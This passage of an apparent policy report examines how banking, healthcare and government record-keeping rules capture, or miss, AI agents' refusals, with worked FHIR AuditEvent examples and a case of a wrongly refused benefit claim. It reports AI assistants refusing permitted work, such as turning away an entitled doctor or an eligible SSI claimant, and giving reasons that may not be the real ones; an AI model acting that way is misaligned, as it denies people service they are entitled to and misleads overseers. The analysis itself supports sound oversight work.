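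The last case falls under a separate part of Regulation B, which bars lenders from making statements that would discourage a reasonable person from applying because of a prohibited basis, such as race, religion, national origin, sex, age or income from public assistance. Irregular income isn't a prohibited basis, so the assistant's reply to the freelancer wouldn't normally count as discouragement. It could if the assistant gave that reply only to customers with foreign names.

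The retention rules are also weakest for discouragement. The 25-month period mainly covers records of applications, and someone the assistant discourages may never apply. The bank could therefore break the rule on discouragement in a conversation that Regulation B doesn't clearly require it to keep.

The law in this area has been changing, so a lender has to check which version applied on the date of a conversation. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, proposed to narrow the rule on discouragement and to remove liability for neutral practices that have unequal effects.

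Under the proposed version, an unequal refusal rate like the one in the uneven month would no longer be enough to prove a violation. A customer would need evidence that the bank treated people differently because of, say, their national origin, or that it made a discouraging statement. Refusal counts would therefore become less useful as legal evidence, while the text of each conversation would become more useful. An investigator could compare what the assistant told two customers with the same income who wrote in different languages.

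The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires a register with an outcome for each application, which Regulation B does not. Covered lenders report whether they made the loan, denied it, or approved it without the applicant accepting. They also report whether the applicant withdrew or the lender closed the file as incomplete. The register includes applicants' race, ethnicity and sex, so regulators can compare denial rates between groups. This is close to the completeness rule for agents, with a separate code for each kind of outcome.

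The act covers loans secured by a home, so the register wouldn't include the car loan. The register also leaves out requests for prequalification, in which a customer asks whether she would probably qualify. If the bank's assistant tells her that she wouldn't get a mortgage, Regulation B may treat this as a denial and require a notice, but the bank wouldn't have to enter it in the register. If assistants answer more of these early questions, the register could show fewer denials while the bank turns away just as many people.

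### What bank supervisors ask for

Bank supervisors view the assistant as a possible source of model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a model that is wrong or misused. Under the 2011 US guidance, known as SR 11-7, banks should document their models, have independent staff test them and monitor their performance. The guidance defines a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, which describes a credit-scoring model better than a conversational assistant. The banking agencies' April 2026 revision appears to exclude generative and agentic AI. If so, the guidance would cover a credit-scoring model that the lending assistant calls, but not the language model that decides whether to call it.

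Canada's banking and insurance supervisor takes a broader approach. Its Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, explicitly includes AI and machine learning methods in its definition of a model. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that name AI agents among the systems they would cover.

These documents focus on governance, such as keeping an inventory of models, testing them before use and monitoring them afterwards. They are less specific than FINRA about prompts and outputs, but a duty to monitor can still give a bank a reason to count refusals. If the lending assistant refuses 2% of requests one month and 6% the next, after the provider updates the model, the bank's risk staff should want to know why. A dashboard of completed applications might show only a drop in volume, which staff could mistake for slow business.

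### Has a regulator penalised a firm over an agent's logs?

There don't appear to be any public enforcement cases or examination findings about an AI agent's missing logs. Diamond and Sheridan use a hypothetical example instead, in which a compliance officer drafts a supervisory procedure with a personal ChatGPT account and keeps none of the prompts. The procedure lacks key elements, and FINRA alleges both record-keeping and supervision failures.

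The closest real cases concern employees who discussed business in text messages and other channels that their firms didn't preserve. SIFMA counts over 90 such SEC cases, with penalties of more than $2.2 billion. Missing records can lead to large penalties even when regulators find no other violation, which was one of SIFMA's complaints. Diamond and Sheridan imagine almost the same situation, with a personal chatbot account in place of text messages. A client-facing assistant is different because the firm controls the channel and could have recorded it.

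The SEC's present leadership is unlikely to bring similar cases over AI records. Two commissioners publicly criticised the earlier penalties, and Diamond and Sheridan don't expect large fines for firms that fail to treat prompts as records. Judging by the title of *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026), examiners' main concerns for the coming year seem to lie elsewhere. But a later administration could take a stricter view, and a brokerage that kept no conversation logs in 2026 can't create them afterwards. Refusing a mortgage or car loan carries a more immediate risk, because the customer can complain to the CFPB or sue without waiting for the SEC to decide whether prompts are records.

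## What do healthcare rules record about access, attempts and denials?

Since 2005, US hospitals and health insurers have had to record activity in the systems that hold patients' data. Under federal rules, an unauthorised attempt to open a patient's record is a security incident even if it fails, so hospitals have a reason to log attempts that the record system denies. The rules are less clear about requests that a model refuses before they reach the record system.

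Suppose a hospital gives its staff a clinical AI agent that can open patients' records, draft notes and prepare requests to insurers. If a nurse asks for a record she has no right to see, either the record system can deny access or the model can refuse the request. The hospital's privacy officer, who investigates possible misuse of records, would find very different evidence in the two cases.

### What HIPAA leaves to the hospital

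HIPAA is the main US health privacy law. Its Security Rule covers insurers, most healthcare providers, and the contractors that handle patient data for them, known as business associates. The rule's audit-control standard, in eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, is one sentence long. It requires "hardware, software, and/or procedural mechanisms" that record and examine activity in systems containing or using electronic patient data. It doesn't list the events to record or the fields each entry needs.

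Several other provisions of the rule also affect what a hospital logs:

| Provision | Status | What the hospital must do | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit controls | Required | Record and examine system activity | Which events to record, and in how much detail |
| Activity review | Required | Regularly review records such as audit logs and access reports | How often, and who does it |
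| Unique user identification | Required | Give each user a unique name or number | Probably whether an agent needs its own |
| Log-in monitoring | Addressable | Monitor log-in attempts and report discrepancies | Whether this is reasonable in its setting |
| Incident response | Required | Respond to security incidents and document them with their outcomes | How to detect them |

Log-in monitoring is "addressable," which means a hospital may skip it only if it documents why monitoring would be unreasonable and adopts an equivalent measure where one is reasonable.

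The rule covers software that opens records, since it limits access to "persons or software programs" with access rights. It is less clear whether its requirement for user identifiers applies to an agent, because it defines a user as a person or entity with authorised access, and an agent may not be an "entity". Giving the agent its own identifier is still the sensible choice, as the bank BNY does with its digital employees.

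The audit standard probably covers the assistant as well as the record system. Staff type patients' names and symptoms into the assistant, so it is a system that uses patient data. But the hospital chooses which of the assistant's activities to record, and the rule doesn't mention refusals.

The best argument for recording model refusals is that the definition of a security incident includes attempted unauthorised access. A nurse who asks the assistant for her neighbour's record has arguably made such an attempt, whether the record system or the model stops her. The hospital must document incidents it knows about or suspects, but it can't suspect an incident that left no trace. If another company hosts the assistant and handles patient data for the hospital, its contract must require it to report any incident it becomes aware of.

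This argument doesn't cover a case where the assistant refused a doctor who was entitled to the record. Her case might fall under the hospital's general duty to keep patient data available on demand to authorised people. The hospital could reply that she could have opened the record system herself. Regulators don't appear to have applied either argument to a model's refusal.

The rule's six-year retention period has a similar gap. It applies to actions the rule requires the hospital to document, including security incidents and their outcomes, but it doesn't clearly apply to every line of an audit log, so a hospital could delete ordinary entries sooner.

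The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, has also given non-binding advice. Its *January 2017 Cyber Newsletter* (2017) describes audit trails as records of activity by application processes as well as by users. That description fits an agent's tool calls, though HHS wrote it before such agents existed.

### The delayed revision

In January 2025, HHS proposed a stricter rule, *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), which would rename the audit standard "audit trail and system log controls". ArentFox Schiff's *Proposed Changes to the HIPAA Security Rule* explains that organisations would have to deploy technology or technical controls that record and identify activity. This seems to rule out relying on procedures alone, which the present wording allows. Organisations would also have to monitor activity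 in real time, according to a summary in the National Law Review. Epstein Becker Green's *HIPAA Security Rule Redline* (2025) shows that attempted access would still count as a security incident.

None of this is in force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS moved the projected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified it from "final rule stage" to "long term actions". The law firm cautions that such dates can change. Judging by the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), vendors of record systems expect to wait at least that long. The association also complains that parts of the proposal defer to outside standards without naming them.

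Hospitals' logging duties still rest on an audit standard that HHS published in 2003. HHS published a final HIPAA rule on 19 November 2026, but it amends the separate Privacy Rule. Hellman (2026) explains in *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* that the new rule strengthens patients' right to see their own information and makes it easier to share data for coordinated care.

### What the FDA requires drug makers to track

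The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more specific rule, 21 CFR Part 11, for companies that keep FDA-required records electronically. It covers a drug maker's manufacturing records, for example, but not usually a hospital's ordinary patient files. eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* requires companies to use secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of actions that "create, modify, or delete" electronic records. A change must not hide the earlier entry, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record.

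Suppose an employee asks a drug maker's agent to change a recorded storage temperature from 9°C to 7°C to make a spoiled batch appear usable. If the agent makes the change, the trail must show when it happened and keep the 9°C entry legible. If the model declines, nobody has created, modified or deleted a record, so the rule doesn't require an entry. The temperature record stays accurate, but an inspector may never learn that an employee tried to falsify it.

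Part 11 does address one kind of failed attempt. Under eCFR's *Controls for identification codes/passwords*, companies whose electronic signatures rely on an identification code and password must detect any attempt to use these without authorisation and report it to their security unit "in an immediate and urgent manner". That would include the employee trying to sign the batch record with a supervisor's password. But if he asks the agent to do it and the model declines, the signing system receives no password and so has no attempt to detect.

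In *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003), the FDA said it would interpret Part 11 narrowly and didn't intend to enforce the audit-trail requirement for the time being. It would still enforce the password controls and the checks on who may perform an operation. Companies also still have to follow the FDA's underlying rules on specific products, some of which require dates or a record of the order of events. The guidance is non-binding and the FDA expected to revise Part 11 afterwards, but the audit-trail requirement was still in the regulation in June 2026.

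### How health systems encode an event

Many health systems exchange data using FHIR, a standard from HL7 that divides health information into units called resources. Two of these are useful for audit trails. AuditEvent records something that happened, such as a user opening a file, and Provenance records how a piece of data came to exist.

HL7's *AuditEvent Definitions* and *Resource Provenance* both use the word "agent" for any participant, whether a person, an organisation or a device. The table uses their field names.

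| Detail | AuditEvent | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| The software agent | `agent.who`, pointing to a device | `agent.who`, pointing to a device |
| The person it acts for | A second `agent` entry with `requestor` set to true | `agent.onBehalfOf` |
| The outcome | `outcome.code` and `outcome.detail` | No field |
| The data involved | `entity`, which is optional | `target`, which is required |

Provenance is a poor fit for refusals because it requires a `target`. If the assistant declines to write a discharge note, there is no note for the Provenance resource to describe. AuditEvent doesn't require a `target`, so it can record a failed attempt.

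Chains of agents are also hard to record in Provenance. If the clinical assistant asks a second agent to summarise a record, `onBehalfOf` can't name the assistant as the delegator, because the field no longer accepts devices, as it did in Release 4 of FHIR. The hospital can list both programs as participants, but would have to show in some other way which one instructed the other.

The industry group Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE) publishes ready-made patterns for AuditEvents. In an example from IHE's *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)*, an app reads a patient's data for a user named John Smith. The entry lists the app with `requestor` false and Smith with `requestor` true, so a reviewer can see that Smith started the request and the app carried it out. IHE also has a pattern for authorisation decisions based on a patient's consent, in which "Failure" means the service denied access.

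FHIR and IHE's patterns are technical specifications, so they don't bind a hospital unless a law, contract or policy adopts them. They are also still changing. HL7 lists FHIR Release 5 as the current published version, and AuditEvent has trial-use status in that release. A sixth release, which is in ballot, renames some of AuditEvent's fields.

### The same request, denied in two ways

A nurse asks the clinical assistant to open the record of Maria Keller, who lives next door to her and isn't on her ward.

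In the first version, the model calls the record tool. The record system checks the nurse's access rights, denies the request and writes an AuditEvent. This shortened example uses field names from Release 5, with plain text in place of most standard codes:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "AuditEvent",
  "code": { "text": "read" },
  "action": "R",
  "recorded": "2026-11-12T09:14:22Z",
  "outcome": {
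    "code": { "code": "error" },
    "detail": [{ "text": "Denied: no care relationship" }]
  },
  "patient": { "reference": "Patient/4471" },
  "agent": [
    {
      "who": { "display": "clinical-assistant" },
      "requestor": false
    },
    {
      "who": { "display": "nurse-208" },
      "requestor": true
    }
  ],
  "source": { "observer": { "display": "record-system" } }
}
```

In the second version, the model replies that it can only open records for patients on the nurse's ward. It makes no tool call, so the record system logs nothing.

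Three weeks later, Keller complains that the nurse seems to know about her illness.

| The privacy officer's question | The record system denied access | The model declined |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone try to open Keller's record? | A search by patient finds the attempt | The record system has no trace of it |
| Who was it? | The entry names the nurse and the assistant | The chat log may have the nurse's login |
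| Why did it fail? | The access rule that the system applied | The reason the model gave, which may not be the real one |
| Did the nurse see the record this way? | No, the read failed | Apparently not, but the officer should check for other calls |
| Has she tried before? | A search by user and outcome lists earlier denials | Someone has to search or read her conversations |

The officer's search is much easier in the first version, because AuditEvents can be searched by patient, participant, outcome and date. In the second, she can find the attempt only if she thinks to look in the assistant's logs, the hospital has kept them, and the nurse typed Keller's name in a form that a search can find. If she checked only the record system, she would conclude that nobody had tried to open the record.

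The first version is this clear only if the record system can identify the person the assistant is acting for. If the assistant logs in with one shared account for the whole hospital, the entry names the assistant but not the nurse. The record system might also grant the request, since a shared account needs access to every patient's record.

A third version would mislead the officer in the opposite direction. Suppose the model opens Keller's record to check which ward she is on, then declines the nurse's request. The record system would show a successful read with the nurse as the requestor, although the nurse never saw the contents. The officer would need to see the assistant's reply to clear the nurse.

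FHIR's usual way of catching missing entries wouldn't reveal the refusal either. In *Resource AuditEvent*, HL7 recommends that every system involved in an event record it, and treats fewer entries than expected as a sign of a security problem. If the record system had logged a denial but the assistant hadn't, the officer would notice the mismatch. But when the model refuses, neither system's log gives the officer a reason to expect an entry in the other.

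### Could the assistant write its own entry?

The hospital could have the assistant's runtime write an AuditEvent whenever the model declines a request. The entry would list the nurse as the requestor, the assistant as the device, and the runtime as the observer that reported the event. The format allows this because HL7 defines an AuditEvent as a record of an event relevant to purposes such as operations, privacy and security.

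Identifying the patient is the difficult part. The nurse may have typed only "Maria Keller", the hospital may have four patients with that name, and the model declined before looking anyone up. HL7 requires the `patient` field to be accurate if a system fills it in. The runtime could put the name in a text field instead, but a search by patient number would then miss the entry.

`outcome.code` indicates whether an event succeeded or failed, so a refusal, a denied permission and a crashed server could all be recorded as "error". The hospital would need its own code in `outcome.detail` to identify a refusal by the model. HL7 also considers partial success irrelevant to accountability, giving the example of an interrupted scan transfer. That makes sense for a scan, but if an assistant opens one record and declines to open another, an investigator needs to know about that partial success.

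Denials by the record system and refusals by the model also differ in emergencies. HIPAA requires hospitals to have a procedure for getting necessary patient data in an emergency. Many record systems let a doctor override a denial, which is known as breaking the glass, and FHIR has a code for the start of such an override. If a doctor treating an unconscious patient does this, the log will show it. If the model refuses instead, she may have no way to override it. She would probably open the record system directly, and the log would then show an ordinary read with no sign of the delay. Models sometimes refused harmless medical instructions in the tests of robotic health attendants, so the hospital needs a way to learn about such delays.

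### What new guidance for clinical AI records

HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, still a working draft, is the most developed recent guidance on recording AI's role in health data. It requires any resource that AI has produced or changed to carry the label `AIAST`, for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". An optional Provenance resource can add the model, the prompt, the data the model received and the person who checked the result. Because Provenance is optional, software can't conclude from its absence that no AI was involved.

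The guide was designed for data that exists, so a label can show the next doctor that AI helped to write a note, but there is nothing to label if the assistant declines to draft one. HL7 Austria's *EU_AIAuditEvent* (2026) may be a better starting point because it adapts AuditEvent to the execution of AI systems, but it was an early draft in June 2026.

Few published studies seem to measure how well clinical AI systems keep these records. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), the notes of a developers' meeting, describes one live system that follows HL7's draft at two German practices with about ten doctors. Software transcribes the doctor's speech and removes identifying details, and a language model then suggests entries for the patient's record. The doctor approves them, and the system saves each with its Provenance. Its developer, Malte Sussdorff, said connecting the guide to the product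 took about an hour with an AI agent, followed by a day of implementation.

This is useful evidence that a small team can adopt the format quickly, but it comes from the developer's own account and includes no figures on how many records were complete or accurate. The system attaches Provenance when it saves an entry, so a suggestion the doctor rejects would presumably leave no Provenance. A researcher studying the saved entries would see the model's accepted suggestions and miss many of its mistakes.

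The system runs several models in sequence, a setup that HL7's draft didn't address at the time of the meeting. Sussdorff's team saves the transcript as a separate resource with its own Provenance, so a reviewer can tell whether an error began with the transcription or with the model that processed the transcript.

### When an agent turns away a prior authorisation request

Doctors often need an insurer's approval, known as prior authorisation, before providing certain care. The binding US rules on prior authorisation are quite specific about denials, unlike most of the rules above, but they generally apply after a request has reached the insurer.

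A rule that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) adopted in 2024 requires insurers in Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the federal insurance marketplace to give the doctor a specific reason when they deny a request. This requirement took effect in January 2026. Most of these insurers must also decide urgent requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven days, although marketplace plans are exempt from these deadlines. As adopted, the rule didn't cover drugs. Employers' health plans mostly follow separate Labor Department rules, which require a notice giving the specific reasons for a denial and explaining how to appeal.

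Whether an agent's refusal leads to such a notice depends largely on whose agent it is:

| What happens | Notice | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's assistant declines to prepare or send a request | None, because the insurer has received nothing | The hospital's own logs |
| The insurer denies a request | A denial notice with a specific reason | The insurer's authorisation system |
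| The insurer's agent receives a valid request but declines to process it | The insurer still owes a decision | Possibly only the agent's logs |
| A patient asks the insurer's chatbot a general question about coverage | Usually none | The chat log |

The first case is the easiest to miss. Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's AI assistant to request approval for a knee scan, and it declines because the notes don't mention six weeks of physiotherapy. The insurer never receives a request, so its deadline to respond doesn't start and the patient has no denial to appeal. If the doctor doesn't follow up, the patient may believe the insurer is still considering the request. The rules on denial notices don't require the hospital to tell the patient that it was never sent.

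An insurer's duties still apply to a request it has received, even if its agent declines to process the request and it is never entered in the insurer's system. Under Medicare Advantage rules, failing to give the patient timely notice counts as a denial, which the patient can appeal. The agent's refusal doesn't produce that notice, so someone has to check for requests that arrived but were never followed up, just as they would search a two-step log for requests without an outcome.

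Employers' plans also have to respond to some requests that are filed incorrectly. If a patient or her representative contacts the part of the plan that handles benefits and names the patient, the condition and the treatment, the plan must explain how to file properly. It has five days, or 24 hours if the care is urgent. An agent that only replies "invalid request" could leave the plan in breach of this rule.

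An insurer's agent might also make a decision it isn't allowed to make alone. Medicare Advantage insurers must have a physician or another suitably qualified professional review a request before they deny it as medically unnecessary. If the agent rejects a request because the patient hasn't tried physiotherapy, it may have made a medical judgement without that review. The insurer would need the text of the exchange to find out whether it had.

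Missing refusals could also distort public statistics. CMS's 2024 rule requires the insurers it covers to publish each year the percentages of requests they approve and deny. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests, and its agent turns back 1,000 before they enter the authorisation system. The insurer then denies 900 of the remaining 9,000 and reports a denial rate of 10%. If the agent's 1,000 refusals were really denials, the actual rate was 19%.

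## How do governments record automated decisions and refused service?

Someone who needs a disability benefit usually has only one agency to ask, while a customer turned away by a bank can try another. If the agency's AI agent declines to open a claim, the applicant may later have to prove that she tried to make one. Governments have long-standing rules on records, security logs and automated decisions, but most of these rules apply only once a case exists.

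### What missing records did in Australia and the Netherlands

Two scandals that predate AI agents show how missing records can harm people who depend on benefits.

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used data matching to identify welfare recipients the government claimed it had overpaid. A person's entitlement depended on what she earned each fortnight, but the tax office's data gave only her income for longer periods, often a whole year. The government spread that income evenly across the fortnights in each period.

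Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She earned A$26,000 that year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight she was on benefits, when she had earned nothing. No calculation can recover her actual fortnightly earnings from the annual figure. Recipients had to disprove their debts, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

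The royal commission that investigated the scheme reported in 2023 that it was neither fair nor legal. The government's records were also incomplete. Officials had left a law firm's doubts about the scheme in a draft that nobody finalised, and the consultancy PwC never delivered the final report of a review it was hired to do. The commission recommended standards for documenting important decisions and discussions.

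In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments. A parliamentary committee's 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), found that parents often couldn't learn what they had done wrong or which document was missing. The authority had used a self-learning model to select applications for checks. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials who reviewed those applications received no information about why the model had flagged them, so they couldn't have explained the reasons to parents.

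Better records wouldn't have made either policy fair. Robodebt's averaging would have been unlawful however carefully the department documented it. But in both countries, people had to answer an accusation without the evidence they needed. Someone an agent turns away has a similar problem if only the agency or its vendor has a copy of the conversation.

### When is an AI conversation a US federal record?

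The Federal Records Act requires US federal agencies to document their decisions and essential transactions. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), sent to agencies on 21 August, says that using an AI platform doesn't by itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt, reply or log is a record depends mostly on what the agency does with it.

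| Material | Likely status |
|---|---|
| A prompt saved in an agency system and used for official purposes | Record |
| Query results that the agency never acts on | Not a record |
| An audit trail that an employee keeps to refresh her memory | Not a record |
| An audit trail that the agency captures for an investigation | Record |
| Information that an outside platform passively retains | Not necessarily "received" by the agency, so it may not be a record |

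The guidance lists five common uses of AI, including research, summaries and first drafts. In all five, an employee asks a model for help, and none involves an agent that deals with the public.

If a model declines an employee's request to compare two bids, the agency has nothing to act on. The exchange therefore resembles unused query results, which an agency can delete without an approved records schedule.

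A claimant's request is different, because an agency would normally treat a letter asking for a benefit as a record, and it is hard to see why the same request in a chat message should not be one too. The National Archives also says that agencies' policies must protect the rights of people affected by government. But each agency decides for itself what counts as a record, and an agency that considers only whether it acted on the exchange could wrongly conclude that the request is not one.

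Another problem with the rule on audit trails is that a trail may become a record only when someone captures it for an investigation, and the agency may have deleted it by then. For example, if the agency deletes the trail of a March refusal in April as a non-record, the trail will be gone when the claimant complains in June.

A year earlier, the US Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025) set a stricter rule, requiring system owners to retain "all user interactions, including prompts and AI-generated content" as official records. Read plainly, this covers refusals written in prose, though it doesn't single them out. It also means keeping a lot of trivial material, which the National Archives guidance lets agencies avoid.

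### What do federal security rules require agencies to log?

Federal agencies choose their security controls from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53. Its audit controls are more detailed than HIPAA's single sentence, but under both, the organisation chooses which events to log.

| Control | What it asks for | At a benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| AU-2, event logging | Choose which types of event to log, and explain why they are enough to support later investigations | Decide whether a refusal is one of them |
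| AU-3, content of records | What happened, when, where, its source, its outcome, and who or what was involved | Record the claimant, the assistant and the refusal |
| AU-10, non-repudiation | Evidence that a person, or a process acting for one, performed a given action | Link the claim to the claimant who authorised it |
| AU-12, record generation | Make the chosen parts of the system produce the chosen records | Write the entry in the runtime as well as in the claims system |

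NIST's examples of events include failed log-ons and failed attempts to access a system. The requirement to record an event's outcome also suits a log with separate values for refusals, blocks and failures. However, an agency that selects only tool calls under AU-2 can fully meet AU-3 and still have no records of refusals. An auditor could best challenge this gap through the explanation that AU-2 requires, because the agency would have to argue that a log without refusals is enough to investigate a complaint about a refusal.

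M-21-31, a 2021 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), set minimum logging requirements across government after a series of cyberattacks. Agencies had to keep most logs readily available for 12 months and in cheaper storage for another 18. The basic log fields include a timestamp, a user identifier, network addresses and a status code.

Those fields help investigators trace an intruder but are much less useful for finding a refusal. The web server would typically log a refusal with status code 200, like any other successful reply.

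OMB's current memorandum on agencies' use of AI, M-25-21, requires testing before use, continued monitoring and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Where appropriate, agencies must also give people timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place. The memorandum doesn't specifically require them to log requests, although they need a record of a refusal to review it.

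In early 2026, NIST announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission to act. One problem it raises is how to log an agent's actions so that investigators can trace them to a human's authorisation. Such logs would help determine who was behind a tool call, but they wouldn't necessarily include an entry when an agent with a valid identity and full permission makes no call. NIST is also adapting its SP 800-53 controls to AI, including single-agent and multi-agent systems, and could add refusals to the examples of events worth logging.

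### Canada governs decisions, while Britain publishes descriptions

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that make administrative decisions about clients or help officials make them. Before using such a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements for outside review, human involvement and explanations. The department must also document the decisions its system makes and tell clients how to challenge them.

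The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for describing an algorithmic tool to the public. Central government departments must publish a record for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or interact directly with the public.

| | Canada's directive | UK standard |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | An administrative decision, or an assessment that supports one | Significant influence on decisions, or direct contact with the public |
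| Main product | An impact assessment, safeguards and documented decisions | A published description of the tool, its data, its risks and its human oversight |
| What one person can get | An explanation and a way to challenge the decision | General information about how the tool works |
| If an agent declines to open a claim | Depends on whether declining counts as a decision | The tool is probably covered, but the individual refusal isn't |

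A chatbot that only answers questions could fall outside the Canadian directive but within the British standard. If it starts refusing people service, the Canadian directive becomes much more useful to them because it gives them something to challenge. Neither requires a log of every request and action, so a department could publish an exemplary record under the British standard, stating that its assistant "may decline some requests", without knowing how many it declined last month.

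### Can a vendor's model refuse a government request?

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the US government, proposed a clause that would have prohibited some refusals. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) stated that a contractor's AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a company's discretionary policies.

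The draft appeared soon after a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), the dispute reportedly began when the department demanded permission to use the company's model for "all lawful purposes". The government then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

The case for the ban is that an agency answers to courts, Congress and voters, and a software company doesn't. If the law allows an analyst to study extremist propaganda, a vendor's usage policy shouldn't quietly stop the work. The case against it is that lawful requests can still be dangerous or mistaken, and that a vendor may know better than the agency where its model is unreliable. Safeguards can also stop a government employee who is misusing the system. As a compromise, the agency and the vendor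 could agree on the limits before signing the contract, so that neither discovers them through a refusal.

The ban would have been hard to apply to models that learn to refuse during training. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) explains that the ban would have affected filters and other guardrails that go beyond what the law requires. A company can switch off a filter, but the draft specified that companies would not have to retrain models or alter their weights. A refusal learned in training might therefore have been permitted, even though the user would see much the same message as from a filter.

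#### Would anyone have had to record the refusals?

The March draft would have made some refusals a breach of contract without explicitly requiring anyone to record them. It did require vendors to give agencies tools for keeping detailed records of how the system processed government data. Systems that used agents would also have had to summarise their intermediate steps and decision points, and explain why they sent a request to one model instead of another.

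These terms would probably have covered a handover to a second model after a refusal. The refusal itself is arguably a "decision point" too, but a vendor could have read that phrase to mean only steps towards an output. To enforce the ban, GSA would also have needed to know whether a refusal came from company policy, a legal restriction or a mistake by the model.

Law firms disagree about whether the ban survived the next draft, published in June. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026) lists it among the provisions that stayed largely unchanged, while Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) says it was removed. Jenner & Block's account seems more likely to be right because it fits the June draft's narrower licence, which Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed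 AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes as limited to the model's commercially available features. A product's ordinary safeguards could reasonably count as part of what the government is buying.

The final clause took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, which lets the agency change its purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) mentions neither a ban on refusals nor a duty to record them. The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can run its own tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and can suspend use of the model at any time. Those tests could reveal refusals, but only of the government's test questions.

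A contractor must also report some model changes within seven days. As Will describes the clause, these include changes that materially weaken safety guardrails, increase bias or degrade performance. If an update made a benefits assistant refuse twice as many honest claimants, it would in one sense strengthen the guardrails, so the contractor would have to report the update only if it accepted that performance had degraded.

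#### Who would hold the evidence?

Privacy terms may keep the text of refused requests out of vendors' logs. Letson and colleagues explain that the June draft required vendors' audit logs to track data processing "without capturing or displaying actual government data". Prompts and replies are government data, so a log that followed this rule would omit the text of requests, as Solace's does.

The agency would therefore have to keep the conversation itself. GSA's March draft required tools for exporting conversation histories in a machine-readable format, and required vendors to delete all government data when the contract ended. An agency that changes vendors without first exporting its conversations could lose every record of refusals written in prose.

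Even a list of refusals without any text could be sensitive. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a new category, "Government Usage Context", which covers records that reveal how the government works or support inferences about its nonpublic activities. If a model refused 300 questions about one chemical in a week, the topic and the count alone might reveal an investigation.

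Jenner & Block advise contractors to document cases in which commercial models decline government queries, so that the contractors can comment on the clause and defend themselves if questions about compliance arise later. That gives contractors a reason to record refusals of requests from officials, but less reason to record refusals of requests from claimants, who aren't party to the contract.

### What have public auditors found?

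No government auditor appears to have requested an AI agent's logs and published a report of what was missing. Audits of older systems suggest that many agencies would struggle to provide such logs.

In December 2023 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on how well 23 agencies had carried out the logging memorandum M-21-31. The agencies were due to reach its most advanced logging level by August 2023. Three had done so, three were at the basic level, and 17 were below it. The GAO audited security logs, so its report doesn't show how many agencies keep records of conversations with AI assistants. But an agency that can't yet collect standard log-on and network records is unlikely to have a complete record of what its assistant declined to do.

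The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that only three met all the court's basic requirements. In the UK, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the government had published only 33 records under the transparency standard as of January. Agencies may therefore not know which tools they have, let alone what each tool refused. These figures are more than a year old, and agencies may have improved since.

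### The claim that nobody opened

Supplemental Security Income (SSI) is a US benefit for disabled and older people with little money. Suppose the Social Security Administration runs an assistant that can open SSI claims. On 3 March, a disabled woman asks it to open one and mentions that she works six hours a week. The assistant makes no tool call and tells her that people with jobs can't get SSI. This is wrong, because SSI allows some earnings. In May a friend persuades her to apply by phone, and the agency approves her claim.

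SSI payments can start no earlier than the month after a person applies. An application in March could have brought her payments for April and May, but with an application in May, payments can't start before June. Two months of income therefore depend on what happened in the chat.

**Is there a decision to appeal?** Social Security appeals normally begin with an initial determination, and the agency may say it never made one because it had no claim to decide. This argument is harder to make in other systems. Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, must offer a hearing when an agency denies a claim or fails to act on it with reasonable promptness. Dutch administrative law treats both a written refusal to decide and a failure to decide on time as decisions that a person can challenge. A refusal in a chat window is in writing, but the agency could dispute that its assistant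 had authority to refuse. The AI Act, which classes many systems that decide on public benefits as high-risk, leaves similar room for argument.

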